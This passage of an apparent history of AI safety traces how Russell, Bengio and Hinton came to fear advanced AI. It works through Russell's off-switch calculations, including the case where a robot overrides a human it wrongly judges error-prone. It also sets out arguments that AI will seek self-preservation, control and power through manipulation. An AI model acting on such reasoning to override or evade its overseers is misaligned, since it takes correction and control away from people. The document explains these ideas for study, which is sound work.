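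An open letter came out a few days later. *Quanta* credits Russell with drafting it, but according to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, he wrote the first version of the letter and the attached research agenda with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the institute. A notice from CSER in Cambridge, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by January 11. Thousands more people signed later.

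Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, all signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), although none of them appears in the photograph from San Juan. Sutskever, Norvig, Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich (then president of AAAI) and the founders of DeepMind also signed. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser signed it too.

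The signatures don't show that all these people were worried about extinction in 2015. The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid unspecified pitfalls, and they wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do." Few researchers could object to that, and the letter didn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, who had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex," signed it, and so did LeCun. The signatures matter mainly as evidence that, after January 2015, hardly any leading AI researcher could plausibly claim never to have come across the idea that the long-term safety of AI was a subject for research.

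Russell and his fellow organizers also presented safety research as the field's own concern. They wrote that concerns about the benefits of AI to society had motivated the AAAI panel, and they didn't mention LessWrong. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter that December as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). The ten listed authors were academics, a Microsoft researcher and company founders, and none was from MIRI or the Oxford institute. Skeptical professors could now support safety research without seeming to join a movement.

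At the end of the meeting, Musk announced a gift of $10 million. Nearly 300 groups applied for grants, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. In the institute's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. The institute had an obvious interest in reporting its own success, and scientists will apply for new funding whether or not they are worried about the risk. But a grant lets a researcher hire students to work on a problem, which the AAAI panel had never been able to offer.

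In 2015, Russell addressed about 500 people at AAAI's annual conference and appeared on panels with Bostrom and with Nate Soares, who had become head of MIRI. For a public lecture in Cambridge, he announced that the field needed "a fundamental reorientation," as Krakovna (2015) reports in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*. In July, he and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented an open letter against autonomous weapons, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. Russell therefore worked on both the danger that campaigners against killer robots feared and the one that worried Bostrom, and few other people had credibility with both groups.

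### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's most original contribution was to restate misalignment as a mathematical problem that AI researchers already had some tools to study. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward, such as points in a game, and the machine works out which behavior earns the most. In the late 1990s, while thinking about how people and insects walk, Russell realized that scientists studying an animal have the opposite problem. They can see the behavior and want to know what reward it serves. He called this problem inverse reinforcement learning.

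Russell developed inverse reinforcement learning to explain behavior, apparently without thinking about extinction. He published the first algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. Ng and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel later used it to teach model helicopters to do loops and spirals by working out what expert pilots were trying to achieve. Ng also went on to compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so understanding the technique clearly doesn't lead everyone to the same fears.

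Russell connected the technique to the control problem during a sabbatical in Paris. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, he was on the Metro one winter evening in 2014, going to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI ought to improve the quality of human experience, but that a machine has no information about what that quality consists of. He had already been concerned about the control problem for at least several months, and this idea gave him a way to work on it.

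Russell came to believe that the whole field had built on a mistake. Engineers give a machine a fixed, known objective and the machine optimizes it, an approach that *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model of AI. The better the machine, the more damage a mistake in the objective will do. Russell proposed that the machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what these are, and learn about them from what people do. He and his colleagues called this an assistance game.

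In the simplest example, a human named Harriet cares about paperclips and staples, and one of each is always worth $1 to her in total. She makes two items, and then her robot, Robbie, chooses between making 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55 cents. If she were alone, she would make two staples. But Robbie would infer from this that she strongly preferred staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × $0.55 = $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, and the total is worth $51. She does better by signaling her preferences more accurately, and Robbie does better by interpreting her choice as a signal. Nobody has to program either of them to teach or to learn, because both behaviors follow from solving the game.

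### The off switch

Russell's approach matters most for the off switch. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, as Omohundro had argued. Russell and his colleagues asked whether a machine that was uncertain about its objective would still have that reason.

Suppose Robbie is considering an action, such as booking Harriet a hotel. He thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Harriet knows which. Robbie can act immediately, switch himself off, or explain his plan and let her decide whether to switch him off:

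- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching himself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for Harriet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she lets him go ahead if the action is good and stops him if it is bad.

Robbie therefore prefers to leave the switch in her hands, because he wants what Harriet wants and he learns something new from her decision. He isn't acting out of obedience, and he places no special value on being shut down. In Russell's own version, the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so acting is worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 18.

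The result holds for any set of probabilities. Let *u* stand for what the action is worth to Harriet:

value of acting = average of *u*

value of waiting = average of (*u* if positive, otherwise 0)

Replacing negative numbers with zeros can't lower an average, so waiting is never worse than acting. It is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks the action might be bad. In the example it is better by 4, the expected harm that Harriet prevents (0.4 × 10). If Robbie were certain that the action was good, he would gain nothing by consulting her.

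This was an attractive answer to Burden et al.'s shutdown dilemma. Engineers don't have to specify exactly how much the machine should value being switched off, because the machine works that out from its own uncertainty. It also gave Russell's colleagues a theorem to extend or challenge, which an essay about paperclips had not done.

### When the machine is wrong about people

The proof assumes that Harriet knows what is good for her and acts on it. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones. The value of waiting becomes:

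0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, waiting is worth less than 2 and Robbie should act without her. Russell accepts this and thinks it is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway. But Robbie relies on his own estimate of *e*. If Harriet never makes mistakes but Robbie believes she decides no better than a coin toss, he calculates that waiting is worth only 1 and overrides her, even though his only aim is to help.

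Learning may not correct the machine either. Russell describes a robot that is certain Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true value is 12 cents. As it watches her, it treats her choices as mistakes and settles on 25 cents, the nearest value it can consider. It grows more confident with more evidence, until it is practically certain of the wrong objective and stops asking permission, which brings back the original problem. The stakes would be low with paperclips, but much higher if the machine had to weigh population size against resource use for the whole human race.

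Russell's remedy is never to give a possible preference a probability of zero, but this is hard to do. Harriet might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents on weekends, and a robot that looks for a single number has ruled this out without anyone intending it to. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* points out the opposite danger, that a robot that considered every conceivable pattern would learn only what Harriet wanted at one particular minute in one room.

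The review also refers readers to a critique by Yudkowsky, who doubted that uncertainty solves the problem for long. He argued that once a very capable machine has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. If its picture of their preferences is still wrong, it will resist correction like any other machine. Russell would answer that such a machine should be right by then, provided its initial beliefs did not rule out the truth. The two men agree about the danger but disagree about whether engineers can meet that condition. Their dispute is much more technical than the one most of the field was having with either of them.

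### How much did he owe the rationalists?

In 2016 Russell and several colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In the acknowledgments of *Human Compatible*, he thanks the center's main funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. He credits the book's main technical ideas to work with the center's members, including Andrew Critch, formerly of MIRI. Toby Ord and Tegmark commented on early drafts.

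In the notes, Russell cites a 2004 proposal by Yudkowsky as having "the same general flavor" as his own first principle, that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences. He also cites Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion, several technical papers from MIRI, and Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex on what AI researchers think of the risk. Few mainstream professors would have admitted to reading so much of this literature. But Russell published the notes six years after he became convinced, so they are better evidence of what he found useful later than of what first changed his mind.

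Russell had plenty of other sources. He cites Turing's lecture on machines taking control, calls Wiener's 1960 article a rare exception to the optimism of its time, and traces the worry back to an 1847 American magazine article. Much of his mathematics also has a separate history. In the 1960s, the game theorist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyze players who don't know each other's preferences, and in the 1970s economists studied a version of inverse reinforcement learning. Russell could have developed assistance games without reading LessWrong, though he might not have seen why anyone needed them.

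*Human Compatible* then reached people whom Bostrom had not persuaded. The *Book Review* valued it partly as proof that a top AI scientist considered the subject worth a book, and admired how ordinary Russell made the risk sound. He began with familiar technology, such as social media programs, which he said maximize clicks by making users more extreme and therefore easier to predict. The reviewer thought the evidence for this was weak. Russell also criticized his colleagues sharply, and replied to Ng's remark about Mars that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Yoshua Bengio read the book.

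Russell would almost certainly have noticed the risk without the rationalists, since he had done so by 1995. He might well have become concerned about it, perhaps a few years later than 2013, as deep learning kept improving and Bostrom or Omohundro supplied the argument. It seems less likely that he would have acted as early as he did, because Tallinn had helped pay for the meeting in San Juan, a researcher from Bostrom's institute had helped draft the letter, and a funder close to effective altruism supported the center. Given Russell's reputation, Berkeley might eventually have found other donors, but probably not by 2016, and not for work on superhuman machines.

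The One Hundred Year Study suggests how mainstream researchers further from these groups treated catastrophic risk. In 2016 it dismissed the idea of superhuman robots, and Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that tribalism led researchers to defend AI against what they took to be an attack. If he was right, the outsiders' warnings had provoked some of the resistance he then had to overcome.

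## Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio accepted Russell's argument about four years before it alarmed him. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He read *Human Compatible* in 2019, before publication, and still felt good about his research. In August 2023, he tried to explain the delay in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, writing that he understood the danger of misalignment intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally." He gave several interviews in the years before ChatGPT, so parts of this memory can be checked against what he said at the time.

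### What he said before ChatGPT

Bengio first encountered the idea that AI could end humanity in about 2013, he recalls in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023. He seems to have given it little weight at first. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a LessWrong thread from 2017, a commenter remembers meeting him at a conference three years earlier and finding him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue." He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in January 2015, but Bart Selman described that letter as a way to calm the hysteria in the press, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*.

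A year later, Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Bengio whether an AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio replied that nobody built AI that way. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, from millions of examples and only at specialized tasks. He joked that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He agreed that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences, but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

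LessWrong readers disagreed about Bengio's position on AI risk. V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, grouped him with Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun as public skeptics of imminent human extinction. One reader answered that Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was far off but approved of other people working on its safety. Another complained that Bengio had addressed only imminent danger and not danger that might come later. David Krueger, then a PhD student in Bengio's lab, wrote that he had discussed the subject with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue."

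In January 2017 Bengio attended a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. When Conn suggested in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017) that he hadn't thought about AI safety as much before the conference, he agreed. He said of the people who worked on it, "it's not a community I really knew before." Russell's talk inspired him. He also signed the 23 principles from the meeting, though he thought one of them went too far by requiring assurance that machines' goals were aligned with human values. He suspected that machine learning would never capture some innate human values, and that perfect alignment might therefore be impossible. Someone who believed this and also expected superhuman machines soon would have had good reason to be afraid.

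In October 2017, the host of the podcast Voices in AI asked Bengio whether people would one day build an AI as versatile as a human. "Certainly," Bengio said, but he refused to say when. He compared AI researchers to climbers who can't see what lies behind the mountain in front of them. If there was no higher mountain behind it, existing ideas and enough computing power might get them to the top in perhaps ten years, but if there was one, they could be stuck for a hundred.

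Bengio later recalled his old estimate as "decades to centuries" in the essay and as 20 to 100 years in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, but in 2017 he hadn't ruled out ten years. In the FAQ, an imaginary skeptic uses the mountain as a reason not to worry. Bengio replies that there may or may not be another mountain, and that with extinction at stake it is wiser to prepare for the possibility that there isn't. So part of what changed between 2017 and 2023 was how he thought people should act when they don't know how much time they have.

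### A grant for safety research

Bengio writes that before 2023 he was glad some people studied AI safety but was content to carry on with his own work. He doesn't mention that his institute, now called Mila, had received money to study it. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a grant of $2.4 million over four years for research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and his co-investigators got $1.6 million of it, at $400,000 a year, the most he said he could use productively. Open Philanthropy found "significant overlap" between his views on safety and its own, although some of its technical advisers had reservations about his research plan. It also wanted to interest talented students in the subject, and many of the best young researchers passed through his lab.

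Commenters in the LessWrong thread about the grant credited the Asilomar conference and Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at the institute, with influencing Bengio. The conference probably didn't start his interest, because he told Conn there that it had been useful "in the context of doing this grant," apparently the same one. Krueger had known Bengio longer, having done his master's degree under him, and Bengio has since confirmed that Krueger exposed him to these ideas. Krueger also posted on LessWrong, so this is close to the imagined case of a student who brings the argument to a senior researcher.

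Bengio had therefore acted on the risk, in a small way, before he was very concerned about it. A scientist can accept money to work on an interesting problem that he expects to matter in fifty years. Bengio also continued his main research, which aimed to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which psychologists call "system 2" thinking. Success would bring human-level AI closer.

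### The Montreal Declaration

Over the same years Bengio worked closely with ethicists, which makes him a good test of whether AI ethics leads people to worry about loss of control. In 2017 he began talking to colleagues in the social sciences and humanities about legal and ethical limits on AI. These discussions led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, published in 2018. Its ten principles cover matters such as privacy, equity, democratic participation and the environment. The Montreal Declaration also states that only a human may decide to kill. From 2020 to 2022 Bengio led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and then worked with UNESCO on AI governance.

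None of this made him worry much about losing control of machines. Bengio recalls expecting AI to turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Ethicists had campaigned hardest on those two subjects. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would become relevant only in a distant future.

One of the ten principles, prudence, was close to his later position. Under it, developers should consider both the harmful and beneficial uses of their research, and should restrict public access to an algorithm if its misuse would probably endanger public safety. Yet Bengio writes that before 2023 it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some code should be kept from the public. He may have forgotten the clause or never thought of applying it to his own laboratory.

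The work did help him later, once he was looking for solutions. He told Obsolete that thinking about catastrophe was "a natural continuation" of his eight years with philosophers and social scientists. Ethicists already wanted many of the measures he began to ask for, such as audits and public oversight of companies. He also rejects the idea that anyone has to choose between addressing present harms and future ones. He compares this to climate change, where a threatened country has to cut its emissions and also adapt to the warming that has already happened.

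### Convinced but not worried

Until he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Bengio might have said that people would simply build intelligent machines to do what they wanted. Russell convinced him that this was harder than it sounded. But human-level AI still seemed very far away, and the systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected AI to bring society large benefits long before it became dangerous. And he doubted that anyone could design safety measures for dangerous machines yet, since they would probably work quite differently from existing ones.

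Bengio later gave a less flattering explanation. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Robert Wiblin (2026) reminded him that he had reportedly told the *New York Times* in 2019 that such worries were "ridiculous." Bengio thought he had been talking about the *Terminator* films, which involve time travel, but he admitted that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was remote. He said that he was working to make AI smarter and "you want to feel good about your work," and that money was not a factor.

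It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because people can't easily observe their own unconscious motives, least of all seven years later. Wiblin, who shares Bengio's worries, pointed out that skeptics explain the views of people like the two of them in the same way, saying that they have read too much science fiction or want their safety work to matter. But if Bengio is right about himself, he had a reason not to dwell on a good argument, so hearing one earlier wouldn't have been enough without something that made the distant date impossible to believe.

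### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some odd cases in which it produced nonsense, which suggested that it was still poor at deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, though, he was increasingly impressed. He realized that the best systems had largely mastered language and could more or less pass Turing's test of whether a machine can converse like a person, which he hadn't expected at all. In March 2023, GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT had, probably without any fundamental change in design. More computing power, longer training and better data seemed to have been enough.

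Bengio's own research made this more alarming to him. For more than two years he had been working on a new way to train large neural networks that might give them the reasoning ability they lacked. If scale alone had produced so much, and he or somebody else could supply that ability, human-level AI might be close. He shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence in the essay and 95% in the FAQ. The public saw the same chatbot, but few people could judge as well as he could how much work remained.

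On March 22, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. It quoted one of the Asilomar principles that Bengio had signed in 2017. His name was first on the list of signatories, followed by Russell's. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but none of the leading laboratories paused in response.

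Bengio begins his explanation of why he signed the letter with misuse. Language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about people and society, which criminals or hostile governments might exploit. With a little extra training, at almost no cost, someone could turn a harmless model into a malicious one. He adds that people could also turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, as the program Auto-GPT showed. Auto-GPT came out just after the letter, so at most it strengthened a concern he already had.

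By his account, he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He was slow to accept this. He told TIME in late August that it was like acting well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone." He hoped somebody would reassure him and talked to people who thought AI would be fine, but they didn't convince him. He wrote the FAQ partly to find a good reason not to worry. He says his feelings for his family, including a grandson who was then 20 months old, made him face the question. He thinks reasoning alone is too weak to overcome the wish to look away.

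### What the older argument contributed

Bengio told Obsolete that when his estimate of the timing changed, the rest followed like "one plus one equals two." Nobody knew how to make such a machine safe, and it might be only five years away. The FAQ contains a more exact version, in which he asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
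- B: If A happens, somebody will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: If A happens, somebody will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: If the AI does become dangerous in either way, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

where the middle part is the chance that B or C happens, treating the two as independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5 and D has a probability of 0.8. The risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075, or 7.5%. A researcher who agrees about everything else but gives A a probability of only 0.02 gets 0.3%, which is 25 times lower. Bengio's position in 2019 was something like this. He could accept Russell's whole argument, which bears on C, and still see little to worry about.

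But if the researcher expects superhuman AI and has never heard of misalignment, C drops out of the calculation, and the same numbers give a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. That is two thirds of the earlier estimate, all of it from misuse. Bengio had talked about misuse since at least 2016, so ChatGPT would probably have frightened him in 2023 even if nobody had ever written about misalignment. He would have been less likely to see that a machine could be dangerous even when everyone involved had good intentions.

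He could draw on existing work for that. In the FAQ he repeats Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about machines that seek survival and power, which he credits to the AI safety literature. He also refers readers to an overview by Oliver Sourbut, published on LessWrong that May, of why people might be unable to unplug an AI. In the essay he borrows a comparison from Allan Dafoe, who had led research on AI governance at Bostrom's institute. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard and uses the example to explain why decision-makers should take precautions before scientists are certain.

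He also had people to talk to. Most of the 15 he thanks in the essay seem to have been students and colleagues in Montreal, but at least two, Krueger and Sören Mindermann, had worked on AI safety for years. In 2018 Mindermann had written a paper with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute on why a machine can't infer an irrational person's preferences just by observing their behavior. A professor who became alarmed about AI in 1990 would have had nobody like them nearby.

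Bengio would therefore very likely have become concerned about catastrophic misuse in 2023 without the rationalists, if ChatGPT had still appeared when it did. He told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other," so his change of mind probably didn't depend on a chance conversation. Concern about loss of control might have taken him longer, perhaps a year or two, if he'd had to piece the argument together from Wiener and Omohundro while coming to terms with the value of his life's work. He could hardly have taken a public stand as early as March, because the letter came from an institute that Tallinn had co-founded and that had been collecting scientists' signatures since 2015.

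### His work since 2023

In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on advanced AI, modeled loosely on the reports of the UN's climate panel. An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, with Mindermann as scientific lead and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries. That edition treated loss of control as one risk among many, alongside fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

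Bengio also changed his own research. In June 2025 he launched the nonprofit LawZero with $30 million in funding to build AI that is safe by design, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. The donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, so the organized field again paid for much of the work.

LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Developers train an ordinary language model to predict what a person would write next and then reward it for answers that people like. He thinks the prediction training teaches the model human drives such as self-preservation, and the rewards teach it to please people even when that means deceiving them. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts, such as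 mathematical proofs and measurements, from records that somebody said something. If the data contained many claims that the Earth is flat, the system would look for the best explanation of those claims and conclude that the people who made them were mistaken.

Such a system would have no goals of its own. Companies could first use it as a guard on their existing AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. In 2023 Bengio noted that somebody could easily build an agent around a harmless question-answering system. He now wants to do that himself, by asking the system which action is likely to achieve a goal safely, and he believes the mathematical guarantees would also apply to the agent. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that he had not yet published the mathematics.

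Others doubt that it would be competitive. A commenter on the interview expected an army whose AI shoots by itself to beat one whose AI advises soldiers where to aim. Another feared that reckless companies would ignore an honest AI's warning that their plans would probably kill everyone. LawZero had raised only about $35 million by then, and a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio concedes that the project may fail or come too late, but he says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable and that he sees no better path.

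His growing confidence in a technical solution has changed which danger worries him most. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a worldwide dictatorship by a small group that controls powerful AI is probably more likely than loss of control. A safe AI would still obey whoever owned it, so he wants a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI together and agree not to use it to dominate others. His most urgent request to the companies was not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation, a form of the self-improvement he had dismissed in 2016. He called letting them do so the "most crazy, dangerous bet" the companies were on track to make.

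## Geoffrey Hinton, with Yann LeCun as a comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, is the mainstream researcher most likely to have come to fear AI through his own technical work. He had studied neural networks since the 1970s, mostly while his colleagues thought the networks would never be useful. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than its competitors, and most of the field switched to his approach. Google bought the three men's company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years. By his own account, he became alarmed after comparing computers with brains in an effort to improve the computers.

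### Why copies matter

*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that Hinton spent his last few years at Google on "mortal computing," an attempt to build AI from chips that work more like a brain. An ordinary neural network stores the strength of each connection between artificial neurons as a number, called a weight, whereas in a brain the strength is a physical property of the connection. Hinton hoped that chips with physical weights could do with 30 watts what now takes a megawatt. But nobody could copy the weights from one such chip to another, so a chip's knowledge would disappear when the chip broke.

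The comparison showed him how much ordinary computers gain from being able to copy a network exactly. In a lecture abstract, Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical copies that study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Suppose that three copies of a network all have a certain weight set at 2.0. After studying its own data, one copy would raise the weight by 0.3, another would lower it by 0.1, and the last would raise it by 0.4. The average change is +0.2, so all three copies set the weight to 2.2:

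new weight = old weight + average change across all copies

The copies do this for every weight in the network. Afterward they are identical again, and each has learned from data that only the others saw.

People can't share knowledge this way. No two brains have the same wiring, so a list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. A teacher has to say or do something, and the student has to adjust her own brain until she gives similar answers. Hinton had studied a machine version of this, called distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's answers. It works better if the teacher also shows which other answers came close. An art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but oddly like a Raphael tells the student more than one who only names the painter.

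Even good teaching is slow. If, for illustration, a network has a trillion 8-bit weights and speech carries 50 bits a second, reading the weights aloud would take about 5,000 years.

Hinton was also struck by how much these networks knew for their size. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the network behind ChatGPT perhaps a trillion, yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). He suspected that backpropagation, the standard training method he had helped develop, might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain uses. He had assumed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better.

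He also had to decide whether the networks understood what they had learned. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said he was shocked that PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, could explain why a joke was funny. He had once answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron," and he later tried the joke on ChatGPT. It explained that the space before "moron" suggested the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton argues that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands what someone is saying, which is his reply to people who dismiss language models as autocomplete.

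Averaging weights explains how a system could know more than any person, but it is less clear that it would make the system better at planning or inventing. The copies also need new data to learn from. Still, the argument rests on details of hardware and training that Hinton knew as well as anyone alive, and it owes nothing obvious to Bostrom or the rationalists. (Bengio repeated it in his own writing that summer.)

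### How a better mind becomes a threat

A machine could be far more intelligent than people and still serve them well, so Hinton's argument that it would be dangerous relies on subgoals, his word for Bostrom's instrumental goals. He expects people to let AI systems choose their own subgoals because this makes the systems more efficient, and he thinks one of the first the systems choose will be to get more control. He compares this to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, which will help him get everything else he wants.

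Hinton also argued from evolution that if several superhuman systems existed and one started copying itself, the system best at copying would displace the others, and being nice to people might not help it win. Two days after the *New York Times* reported his departure from Google, he warned at a conference that machines could learn to manipulate people from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote," Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The machines wouldn't need to act directly if they could persuade people to act for them.

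Hinton could have worked out the argument about control without Omohundro or Bostrom, since AI researchers have used subgoals for decades. But by 2023 the field's standard textbook had included a version of it for 13 years, and Hinton had spoken with Bostrom. His claim to independence is therefore much stronger for the idea that machines will surpass people than for the idea that they will try to take control.

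### What he had heard before 2023

Hinton had noticed the risk at least eight years before he went public. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that it made neural networks look promising, and it didn't bother him that the one in the film destroys the world. By 2015 he was much gloomier. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter that January, and later that year he gave the keynote at the Royal Society meeting where Bostrom complained that people thought the control problem was either hopeless or easy.

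Khatchadourian, who was following Bostrom for The New Yorker, found him talking with Hinton as the meeting ended. Hinton said he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and was in the hopeless camp. He meant partly that governments would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents and said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

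This 2015 exchange is some of the best evidence about Hinton, because a reporter wrote it down at the time. Hinton had met Bostrom, the leading academic advocate of the argument, and was, if anything, more pessimistic than Bostrom about control. Yet he continued his research for more than seven years. In May 2023 he told *The Spectator* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat." That is consistent with the 2015 exchange, since he could have known about the threat and still ignored it.

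A reporter for the New Statesman later asked Hinton why 2070 hadn't been soon enough to alarm him. He said that people care much more about things that will happen in their children's lifetime. He also said he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, but not so quickly. Bengio also thought the danger was remote, but he had to be persuaded that controlling AI would be hard, whereas Hinton apparently believed that all along.

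Hinton doesn't seem to have credited Bostrom, Russell or Yudkowsky with changing his mind. But in a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that he had been slow to see that AI might become smarter than people and make them irrelevant, and that others had recognized this 20 years earlier. He didn't name them, but in 2005 the people saying so most insistently were Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their readers.

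He may also have heard the argument through students and colleagues. Sutskever, his former student, attended the 2015 meeting in San Juan and later helped found OpenAI. In 2023 Hinton said that he and Sutskever talked regularly and that Sutskever was "quite concerned." They had probably discussed the risk before then, though there is no record of Sutskever persuading him.

### Leaving Google

In February 2023 Hinton emailed Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. Grosse told the *New Statesman* that Hinton was worried about the rate of progress and thought there was a good chance of "ending humanity in the next 20 years." The email came before OpenAI released GPT-4 in the middle of March, which rules out a common account of Hinton's change of mind. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, attributes the change to an epiphany after that release. PaLM, ChatGPT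 and the work on mortal computing all fit the dates better.

Hinton says his conversation with Grosse encouraged him to leave Google and speak out. Grosse worked on AI safety, so this is some evidence that the organized field influenced Hinton's actions. But Hinton was already alarmed when he wrote to Grosse.

Hinton had more reasons for leaving Google than news reports suggested. Hamilton wrote that Hinton had resigned specifically to share his concerns. Hinton told *The Spectator* that he was 75 and found technical work harder, that he could praise Google more credibly from outside, and that anyone who works for a company censors himself a little. In a later interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said that he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to warn people. He focused on the existential threat because people already recognized the other dangers, while many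 called this one science fiction.

That last remark matters for the counterfactual because Hinton chose his emphasis partly in response to an existing public argument about extinction, which the rationalists had done a great deal to start. Without that argument, he might have said more about jobs, fake news and autonomous weapons, which also worried him.

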